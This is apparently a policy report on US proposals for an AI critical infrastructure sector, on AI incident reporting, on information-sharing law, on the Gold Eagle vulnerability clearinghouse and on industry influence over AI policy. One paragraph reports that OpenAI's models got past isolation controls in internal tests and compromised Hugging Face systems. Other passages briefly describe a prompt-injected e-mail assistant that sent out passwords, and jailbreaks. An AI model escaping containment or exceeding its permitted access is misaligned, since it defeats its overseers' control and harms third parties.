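The United States has 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, in which government and companies work together through voluntary partnerships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI as a sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector broadly, from chip factories and data centres to AI models and the platforms that deliver them.

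The proposal relies on four conditions that CISA devised for new sectors. The members must provide a common function, and the loss of that function must cause severe damage. Existing rules must be inadequate, and official coordination must bring a real benefit.

AI probably meets the second condition, or soon will, because so many other services depend on a few models. The argument about existing rules is also fairly strong. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that no federal agency is responsible for coordinating with data centres and leading the response to attacks on them. Designation would give AI a lead agency, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects it to bring AI companies under the federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Companies could also get free government help, including threat intelligence and incident response, according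 to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create a critical infrastructure sector for space, partly because space systems were already part of so many other sectors. AI is also part of many sectors, as the proposal for an AI sector shows. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while AI has none equal to its risks. That is a good argument for giving some agency the job, but it doesn't prove that the agency needs a new sector to do it.

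The choice of agency is also unsettled. The proposal's co-author Jessica Maksimov favours CISA because it already manages eight sectors and works across government. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expected a turf war, since the commerce and treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. CISA is also short of staff, and the White House left the agency off its AI task force. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, although CISA's acting director planned to hire over 300 people.

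CISA itself, however, seems to be shifting its attention from broad sectors to the particular systems that attackers are most likely to target, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, goes further and argues that critical infrastructure policy is too vague to regulate AI, because almost anything can count as critical. This objection applies less to the proposal's voluntary coordination than to its enforceable data-centre standards.

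Other critics worry about civil liberties. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups have pushed for companies and federal police to exchange more information about US citizens, and that lobbyists want the designation partly for this purpose. A designation doesn't have to include such exchanges. It should limit sharing to attacks and technical flaws, and exclude information about people who protest against data centres.

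In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace the council that had protected private meetings between companies and officials. Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could already add the largest AI developers to the information technology sector, which would be a smaller step than creating a seventeenth sector. If that brought water utilities earlier warnings about the models they use, the case for a full sector would be stronger, but if it didn't, a new sector probably wouldn't either.

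### Why operators don't use the guidance

Operators already have more AI guidance than they can read. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 52 guidance documents from governments, standards bodies, companies and others, and merges their 7,741 recommendations into 258 on 34 topics. At five minutes per recommendation, an employee would need 16 working weeks to get through the original recommendations and about three days for the merged list.

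Merging reduces the number of recommendations but doesn't tell a utility what to do in practice. The researchers therefore broke the 258 recommendations into actions and the things people act on, such as data, models or whole systems. They then sorted the steps by stage of adoption, level of the organisation and responsible team, and linked them to more than 1,200 sources. The pump operator can start with the steps for buying a system and ignore those for developing one.

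Crichton and colleagues identify five reasons why guidance doesn't help organisations adopt AI well. There is too much of it, and the documents overlap or conflict, use language that outsiders can't follow, set goals without explaining how to reach them, and give everyone the same advice. Their own guide still has the last problem, since they wrote it for all sectors, but they plan to adapt it to particular uses later.

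Conflicting advice on explainability is a problem for the pump software. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues want ENISA to stress the need for explainability in all AI systems. The operational technology principles encourage it where possible, but leave open whether today's tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial equipment. A utility could reject an accurate forecasting model under the European advice but accept it, with a failsafe, under the principles. The principles' approach is better for pumps, because a limit on pump starts protects the pipes even if nobody can explain the model's decision.

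A utility may understand well-written guidance and still have no money for a second pressure gauge. Its managers may also receive the guidance after they have signed a five-year contract, when the supplier no longer has a reason to accept new terms. Agencies could deal with the timing by publishing model contract clauses before the longer explanation. Funding is a harder problem, but a regulator that lets a utility recover the cost of the gauge through water bills would do more for security than another set of principles.

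Authors can find most of the other problems before publication. They could give the network manager of a small utility the draft and a supplier's real offer, then watch how she uses the draft for a day. If she can't turn a recommendation into a question for the supplier, a setting on the controller or a task for a colleague, it needs rewriting.

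## Reporting AI incidents and fixing vulnerabilities together

Attackers will sometimes breach a utility that has followed all the guidance. Its managers then have to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal, and consider whether a customer could use the report against them in court. Companies that find a flaw in someone else's software face similar questions, and AI now finds such flaws faster than people can fix them.

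### Two exercises and a playbook

In 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and foreign agencies, held two exercises simulating AI incidents. The first took place in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts from governments and companies, including Amazon Web Services and Palantir, spent four hours on it, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. CISA kept the scenario secret, as it normally does. The second took place in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a training data supplier, and simulated an incident in the financial sector.

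According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what more an AI incident requires than a conventional one. The first exercise may have been most useful for establishing contacts. Clayton Romans, a senior official at the JCDC, told Axios that it helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. Without such contacts, a bank whose chatbot starts leaking account numbers on a Saturday night could lose hours looking for somebody at the model's developer who can switch a feature off.

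CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. Companies helped to write it, and about 150 people from American agencies, companies and foreign governments gave feedback. The playbook is voluntary and does not cover AI safety.

### What to report and who may see it

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers other systems that the AI enables or creates, and information stored on any of these systems. Because it includes imminent threats, a company can report an attack before any damage occurs.

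The definition covers the incident at the water utility, where the e-mail assistant followed a hidden instruction and sent out passwords. It does not clearly cover an attack in which a criminal uses AI to break into a bank's ordinary servers, because the only AI involved belongs to the attacker. The bank can still report the break-in as an ordinary cyber incident, but CISA may then never learn that AI played a part.

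The sender marks each report with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide. The illustrative examples below concern the utility's e-mail assistant.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it directly | The name of the employee whose mailbox leaked |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The exact hidden instruction, while it still works |
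| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus customers who need it to protect themselves | The address that received the passwords |
| TLP:GREEN | The security community, but not the public | A general description of the trick |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to stop such assistants from sending e-mail |

The labels have no legal force of their own, so recipients follow them mainly because they want to keep receiving reports. The more common mistake is to choose a label that is too strict. If the utility marks everything red, the official who receives the report can't pass the address to the security firm that could block it for hundreds of customers.

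The playbook contains two checklists. The first is for sharing information before anyone has confirmed an incident, such as suspicious activity and new methods of attack. The second is for a particular incident or vulnerability. An opinion article in CyberScoop counted the checklist for voluntary sharing among the playbook's most notable parts.

A company can also ask CISA to pass on its information without naming it. This works well when the product is common, but if only one utility in the country runs a certain model on its pumps, neighbouring utilities will know who sent the warning.

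After receiving a report, CISA's staff check it and compare it with other reports. They can then warn other likely victims, work with the supplier on a fix, share the technical details with partner agencies or publish an advisory. CISA is short of staff to do this work.

### The PyTorch attack on the form

The playbook illustrates reporting with an attack on PyTorch, a widely used free toolkit for building AI models. In December 2022, PyTorch's daily test version needed a helper package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The standard installer gave priority to PyPI, so people who installed the test version received the attacker's package without noticing.

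The table puts the main items of an incident report in plain words and fills them in for this case.

| Item | Entry for PyTorch |
|---|---|
| What happened | A malicious public package replaced a genuine one with the same name |
| Dates | 25 to 30 December 2022; PyTorch's developers learned of it on the last day |
| Affected product | The daily test version for Linux, if installed with the standard installer; the stable version was safe |
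| Damage | When a program loaded the package, it copied system details, login keys and files from the user's home folder |
| Technical traces | The malicious file's fingerprint and the internet domain that received the stolen data |
| Repair | Uninstall both packages and change any exposed keys; PyTorch renamed its helper package and reserved the old name on PyPI |
| Label | TLP:CLEAR once PyTorch had published its warning |

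The technical traces are the most valuable entry in the report. If the harbour drone's manufacturer receives the report, its network manager can search the company's records for the domain. If one computer contacted that domain, she knows which login keys to replace that afternoon. If the report left out the domain, even a good description of the attack would alert her to the threat without giving her anything to search for.

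### What each party needs to know

Lucas, a security specialist who took part in a JCDC exercise, praises CISA in *Thoughts* for running it well but criticises "information sharing" as too broad a goal, because it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of senders and recipients. Lucas suspects that companies already have enough channels and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. A company may be in the same group as its customers, competitors and suppliers, and it would not tell all of them the same thing.

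This is a strong criticism, and a group could act on it by listing what each party needs to know after an incident. In the e-mail assistant case, the model's developer needs the exact text of the malicious e-mail so that its engineers can reproduce the failure. The utility needs to know whether the developer has fixed the model, and by what date. CISA needs the address that received the passwords, because the same attacker may be writing to other utilities. A group could agree on three short lists like these much sooner than on a general duty to share.

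Lucas also doubts that AI incidents differ much from other cyber incidents, whereas participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook. The PyTorch case supports Lucas, because the attacker never touched a model and could have used the same trick against any Python program. But the painted deck does call for a different response, since no file on the drone has changed, there is nothing to delete, and the repair may mean retraining the classifier. The sensible answer is to keep the ordinary reporting channels but have the form also record the model's version, the input that caused the failure, and how often the failure recurs when somebody repeats that input. The recurrence rate matters for language models because they can give different answers to the same prompt.

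### What the 2015 information-sharing law protects

A company's lawyers may block a report that its engineers want to send. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely to address this problem. The act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious domain or a method of exploiting a flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks an attack. Sharing is voluntary, and companies may share with each other or with the government.

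Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists the law's safeguards, which include protection from liability and limits on disclosure and on use by regulators. This means a customer can't sue a company for sharing information as the law allows, journalists can't obtain that information through an open-records request, and regulators can't use it to act against the company's lawful activities. APPA, the association of publicly owned American electricity utilities, adds that the law gives limited antitrust protection, which helps when competitors warn each other.

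To be protected from lawsuits over sharing, the company first has to remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection with the threat. If it reports to the federal government, it generally also has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The law protects only the act of sharing, so if an attacker steals customers' data because the utility chose weak passwords, the customers can still sue over the passwords.

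Congress wrote this law before large language models existed, and several kinds of AI information fit it poorly. Stolen model files and poisoned software packages are easy cases, because an attacker has broken into a computer or tampered with its software. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the law excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a user who talks a chatbot into writing attack code may have done nothing else. The developer could argue that its safeguards are a security control and the jailbreak is a way to defeat them, but a court might not agree.

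It is also unclear whether the law covers the painted deck, because its definition of a threat requires an action "on or through an information system", and the crew painted the deck itself. The law probably doesn't cover the drone's mistake in fog at all, or a discovery that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities under their own agreement, but a private contract can't prevent an outsider from suing.

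### A law that keeps expiring

The law originally ran for ten years and expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. After it lapsed again for a few days, an extension signed on 3 February kept it in force until September. Another stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

Cybersecurity Dive reported after the first lapse that officials and executives feared the government was receiving less information about attacks. Their fear was reasonable but not a measured finding, and it would be hard to count reports that nobody sent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that even while the law is in force, companies find it difficult to know whether they can rely on it when they plan how to share information.

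A coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing for the long-term renewal, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the coalition wants Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

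On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the law. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects Paul to lose the chair to the Democrat Maggie Hassan next year, which may make a longer renewal easier. If the law lapses before a longer renewal passes, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they share during the lapse. Working groups should therefore agree in advance what their members will do if that happens.

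### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. The group's task is narrower than sharing information in general.

Suppose two AI companies both want to search for flaws in a free program that engineers use to log in to pump controllers from home. Under the order, the clearinghouse should first coordinate the scanning, so that one company scans this program and the other scans a different one. If one company's model reports 30 flaws, somebody has to confirm which are real. The clearinghouse then decides which repairs are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of patches, the small updates that fix the flaws, to water utilities.

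The White House announced the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. This was 12 days after the order's deadline, although The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating by then. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it seems to focus on banks at first. This is natural because the Treasury runs it, but it makes the scheme less helpful to water utilities.

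Its membership is still mostly unknown. Besides the government departments, it includes infrastructure operators and open-source software organisations that the White House has not named. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source AI models were also taking part but did not identify them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as a likely member and reported that the government had not said who would run the clearinghouse from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

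The White House has said that the clearinghouse is receiving reports and ranking patches, according to CyberScoop's *AI clearinghouse*, but there are no clear public figures for how many flaws have been confirmed or repaired. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that some experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

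Companies have good reasons to hesitate before joining. A list of unrepaired flaws is extremely valuable to an attacker, and the government's security record is mixed. Luta Security, a firm that advises on handling vulnerabilities, points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. The NSA, which the Treasury has to consult, also breaks into foreign computers and might prefer to leave some flaws open, which the order does not prohibit.

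The legal position is also uncertain. The 2015 law favours reports sent through Homeland Security, but the Treasury leads the clearinghouse. An exception for companies that report to their own federal regulator may cover many banks, but AI developers generally have no such regulator. Their lawyers should ask for a written answer on how the law treats their reports before the company sends any. A former security chief at a US immigration agency told GovCIO Media & Research that persuading companies to take part could be one of the scheme's biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

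### Where the repairs get stuck

Luta Security says AI now generates vulnerability reports far faster than people can validate them and fix the flaws.

Suppose an AI company reports 5,000 flaws to the people responsible for the software, and a few months later they have marked 200 as fixed. Only 4% of the flaws have a confirmed fix. The true share could be higher, because some programmers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone. Even if it were five times as high, 80% of the flaws would still be open.

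Validation is the first bottleneck. The volunteers who maintain open-source programs have to read each report, reproduce the fault and discard duplicates before they can repair anything. Luta Security thinks a clearinghouse could do this sorting and turn "AI noise" into useful warnings. Recognising duplicates also requires a common name for each flaw. These names come from the CVE database, which the non-profit MITRE maintains with US government money. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports experts' warnings that the database is buckling under AI-driven threats, old technology and funding disputes.

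The second is deciding what to repair first. Suppose 1,000 newly found flaws affect a large utility that can install five patches a week, and attackers will exploit only 14 of the flaws. Installing every patch would take nearly four years, but installing the 14 that matter would take less than three weeks. Nobody knows in advance exactly which 14 those are, so a better guess is probably the most valuable thing the clearinghouse could offer. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. Even a low share of exploited flaws is not entirely reassuring, because if the total doubles and the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many.

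The last delay is in installing the patch. A utility may be able to stop a pumping station for an update only during a quiet week in winter. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old program with the new one, and AI makes the comparison faster. Publication therefore puts a utility that can't yet install the patch in more danger. Each urgent patch should come with a temporary measure that a small utility can take the same day, such as switching off remote log-ins.

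The clearinghouse has no power to order a repair. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts at the launch were asking whether it could get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more. The government could answer by publishing, every quarter, the typical time from a confirmed flaw to a patch and the share of affected operators that have installed the patch. These figures would not help an attacker, and they would measure progress better than a count of flaws found, which rises even when nobody fixes them.

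### Asking operators to report AI-powered attacks

The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI, met on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that members discussed how to encourage operators of infrastructure, including banking, energy and emergency services, to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, a vice-chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers, which would cover reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection, and Congress would have to provide the protection.

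A bank under attack sees log-ins, commands and stolen files, but it usually can't see whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. Speed may be a clue, although ordinary scripts are fast too. If the bank's incident form asked whether the attack was "AI-powered", the answers would mostly be guesses. The developer of the attacker's model has much better evidence, because it may hold a record of the conversation. If officials want to know how often criminals use AI, they should ask operators for exact times and commands, ask developers for records of accounts they have closed for hacking, and then match the two.

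One recent incident would be hard to classify on any reporting form. EconoTimes reports that during OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This was a break-in for Hugging Face but a safety failure for OpenAI, since no outsider had attacked its models. Both companies made the incident public, but a scheme that accepts only reports of deliberate attacks would have excluded OpenAI's account, which explains the cause.

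### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

The clearinghouse follows the administration's preference for voluntary partnerships over new regulation, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) observes. Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, said in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026) that the United States had "placed a bet" on voluntary sharing as the best model for collective security. The bet is reasonable for some kinds of information. A company that volunteers a report can send it early, include guesses that may turn out to be wrong, and let its engineers talk directly to government engineers.

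The first victims of an attack may stay silent, which leaves later ones without a warning. Suppose an attacker uses the same method against one utility after another, and each victim has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of the first five reports it is about 59% (0.9^5), so the sixth will probably receive no warning. If a legal duty raised the chance of each victim reporting to 80%, the chance that all five stay silent would fall to about 0.03%. These percentages are illustrative, and real victims don't decide independently, but early warning depends heavily on how many companies take part.

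Mandatory reporting already exists in several forms.

| Rule | Who reports | What | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Operators of important services | Significant cyber incidents | 24 hours |
| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
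| US incident-reporting law of 2022 | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The 2022 American law depends on a detailed rule that CISA was due to finish by October 2025, a deadline it missed. The law shows that a duty to report can come with the same protections as a voluntary scheme. A regulator may not punish an operator on the basis of its report alone, and the report is exempt from open-records requests. Companies' fear of punishment is therefore a much stronger argument for such protections than against the duty itself.

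Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. A company facing a penalty may let its lawyers write the report, and they will include as little as possible. It may also report every trivial event to be safe, which would overwhelm the few analysts CISA has left. Requiring companies to hand over every unrepaired flaw would be worse, because an attacker or intelligence service could exploit the resulting collection. China has had a rule of this kind since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline, and Western researchers suspect that its intelligence services benefit. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids most of this danger by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers already know about.

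Aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for half a century. American airlines must report accidents, while pilots and controllers can voluntarily report near misses to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A similar system would suit AI. Operators and developers would have to report confirmed attacks and serious harm within a few days, on a form as short as the one for PyTorch. Reporting jailbreaks, unexploited flaws and near misses would remain voluntary, under a permanent version of the 2015 law that explicitly covers them. The reports should go to an office that does not regulate the companies. That office should tell each sender what it did with the information, because people who never hear back have little reason to report again.

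## How company representatives shape the agenda

Company staff helped to write most of the advice described so far. An outsider with the drafts can usually tell whether a company changed a sentence. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions a group takes up or leaves out, is much harder to detect. Suppose the navy's group spends a year on how harbour drones can recognise painted decks, and never discusses whether radar and two sailors would guard the harbour better. Every sentence of its report could be correct, but the drones' manufacturer would still benefit because the report omits that comparison.

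Nobody has to plan this. Engineers naturally suggest problems they know how to solve, and a drone engineer knows about drones.

| Channel | How it could work in the harbour drone group | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Three manufacturers send engineers, and no port sends anyone | The list of members |
| Scope | The charter covers painted decks but not fog | The list of excluded subjects |
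| Evidence | Only the manufacturer has records of the drone's failures | The source of each figure |
| Drafting | A manufacturer offers its own test as the first draft | The earliest version of the text |
| Hosting and money | The manufacturer hosts the trials and pays the secretary | The budget |
| Supply | The manufacturer can stop updating the software | The purchase contract |

### What counts as capture

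Critics often call this kind of influence regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term more strictly, only for policies that harm the public interest and result from industry influence. By that definition, it isn't capture when a manufacturer persuades the navy to adopt a better test, or when officials write a useless test without industry influence.

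The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy such as private meetings (13), influence through universities (10) and control of information (9).

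Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that big companies use strict rules to keep out competitors. Most also did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and their table may have prompted some of the answers. The 15 interviews also show only how many experts considered agenda-setting important, not how often it succeeded. The examples are more informative than the totals. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials. An AI ethics researcher said that military, police and surveillance uses are ignored because attention goes to chatbots' text and images.

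Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They defined 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The list of patterns is useful for judging a working group, but the totals are less so, because journalists write about conflict and seldom report that somebody quietly dropped an item from an agenda.

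People also use the fear of capture to argue against regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that officials who know little about AI seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests, so hasty laws may expose the public to capture. Wei and colleagues add that some companies accuse others of capture when it suits them. An accusation of capture therefore proves very little, and a group's members would do better to ask who gains when a topic is left out.

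### Counting the seats

The most detailed count of company seats concerns the EU's standards for AI. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as "acceptable" risk, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows these standards can presume it complies with the law. The standards matter for AI in critical infrastructure, though not for purely military systems.

A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards, but the bodies don't publish its members' names. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society groups. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei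 each had four current employees on the committee.

People who advertise their committee work may not be typical of its members. If the committee had 250 members (an illustrative figure), and none of the other 107 worked for a company or consultancy, the share would fall to 31%. The count is good evidence that companies have many seats, but weaker evidence that they have a majority. However, the European Commission acknowledged to the campaigners that industry provides most of the participants. It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and said civil society had clearly more experts in this work than in drafting standards for other safety laws.

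It can also be hard to tell whom a participant represents. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A large arms manufacturer could also join several delegations in NATO's industrial advisory group, which works through national delegations too. Consultants' interests are even harder to identify, because they don't have to declare who pays them.

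The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered complaints about secrecy by citing the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency. According to the campaigners, the same code commits participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others at a meeting. Confidentiality can help people speak freely, but it shouldn't cover who employs them. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures the work is transparent and inclusive.

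Companies also have many seats in some of the groups described earlier.

| Group | People counted | From companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Agency's group on trustworthy AI | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| EU committee on AI standards | 143 found online | 78, including consultancies | 55% |
| NATO's research group on human control | 15 | 1 | 7% |

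The European Defence Agency's group had the largest share of company members and NATO's research group had almost none, but neither set pass marks. The absence of pass marks is therefore weak evidence of company influence, because officials also like wording that commits them to very little.

### The playbook's 21 companies

CISA's playbook on reporting AI incidents names 21 contributors from industry. Eighteen sell AI, cloud computing, security products or related software, and some, such as Microsoft, sell both AI and security products. The other three are financial companies that run critical infrastructure. The list includes no hospitals, water companies, electricity companies or civil society groups.

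The partnership behind the playbook is broader than the playbook's list of named contributors. According to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, its industry participants include infrastructure operators and companies from across the critical infrastructure sectors. Some of them may have commented on the playbook without being named.

The playbook excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics. The companies may have kept these subjects out, since an AI company has an obvious reason to prefer a form that covers an attacker's actions over one that covers whether its product treats people fairly.

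The count doesn't prove that companies led CISA to leave out fairness. CISA is a cybersecurity agency and could easily have chosen the same scope on its own. Its parent department also had the AI Safety and Security Board, which included civil-rights groups, so officials could reasonably have left fairness to the board. Proof would require evidence such as an early draft that covered fairness and a company's comment asking CISA to delete it. The list does show that no industry contributor represented patients, bank customers or household water customers, who might have asked for a wider scope.

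Suppose a bank retrains its fraud filter after an attack, and the new version starts blocking the cards of customers from one poor district. The attack belongs in the playbook's incident report, but the unfair treatment of the customers is outside the playbook's scope. Somebody could have taken that problem to the board until it was dismissed in January 2025. A group that excludes a subject should name the body that covers it and check every year that it still exists.

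### Evidence and first drafts

Companies often have the only records of how their systems fail. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies restrict access to data that policymakers need. It adds that lenient rules on disclosing industry funding give companies considerable freedom to steer academic research.

In public consultations, companies don't use this advantage to flood officials with their own studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected the comments on 40 American consultations and proposed rules concerning AI, and kept 2,664 comments after removing short ones, mass mailings and duplicates. It used a language model to find every source the commenters cited. In a hand-labelled sample, the model found about 90% of the sentences with citations, and about 82% of the sentences it picked did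 contain citations.

Comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information.

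This is a useful correction, but a citation count doesn't measure influence. A company may cite little because officials already trust it, or because it makes its main case in private meetings. A closed working group resembles a private meeting more than a public consultation. Companies may also leave legal citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

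The study suggests a simple rule for such groups. A member who states a fact should supply a source that the other members can check, or the text should mark it as the member's own claim. "The drone recognises 97% of boats" would then become "the manufacturer reports that the drone recognises 97% of boats", and another member would probably ask what the weather was like during testing. The rule should cover every member. In Tran and colleagues' data, 38 of 779 commenters made more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than companies.

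Companies that submit text first have another advantage. Kris Shrishak, a civil liberties researcher and longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it and "can set the frame". The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less those companies have to change.

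For the harbour drone, a manufacturer might offer its factory test, which uses 500 photographs of boats. Other members make the set much better by adding fog, glare and painted decks, but nobody asks whether the test should fly a real drone over a harbour, where waves shake the camera. The manufacturer doesn't have to oppose a sea trial, because its draft didn't mention one.

### Hosts, funders and Eric Schmidt

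A British policy expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can host workshops where policymakers discuss which harms from AI matter most. The host can choose the speakers and the examples. But hosting alone is weak evidence that a company shaped the agenda. CISA held its two AI exercises at the offices of Microsoft and Scale AI, but its own partnership organised them. A sensible precaution is for officials to write the exercise scenarios, including one in which the host's product fails.

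Outside money also pays for staff. One interviewee said that some government posts have no public funding or require third parties to pay for them. Companies can fund these posts, and a technical adviser paid this way may influence which options an official considers realistic.

The best-known dispute about an adviser's private interests concerns Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, and sat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he had invested in AI companies while leading the commission, and that the public could not see these investments. Walter Shaub, a former head of the US government's ethics office, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest, although a legal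 one.

Schmidt's spokesperson replied that Schmidt had complied with all the rules. In his defence, he couldn't decide the commission's advice alone, and many people with no shares in AI companies wanted the government to spend more on AI. Few people knew both the industry and the Pentagon as well as he did.

Compliance is a weak answer because the complaint was about the rules themselves. An adviser can leave the room when the discussion turns to one company's contract, but he can hardly do so when the subject is the whole industry, as it was when the commission's final report urged the government to raise its non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. There is no public evidence that Schmidt's investments changed this advice. But readers in 2021 couldn't judge this for themselves, and the commission could easily have published a list of his holdings.

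### The August letter

Companies can also influence an agenda without joining a group. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter on 27 August 2026 calling for a global effort to improve cyber defence. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and financial companies such as Visa and Mastercard. OpenAI published the letter on its website.

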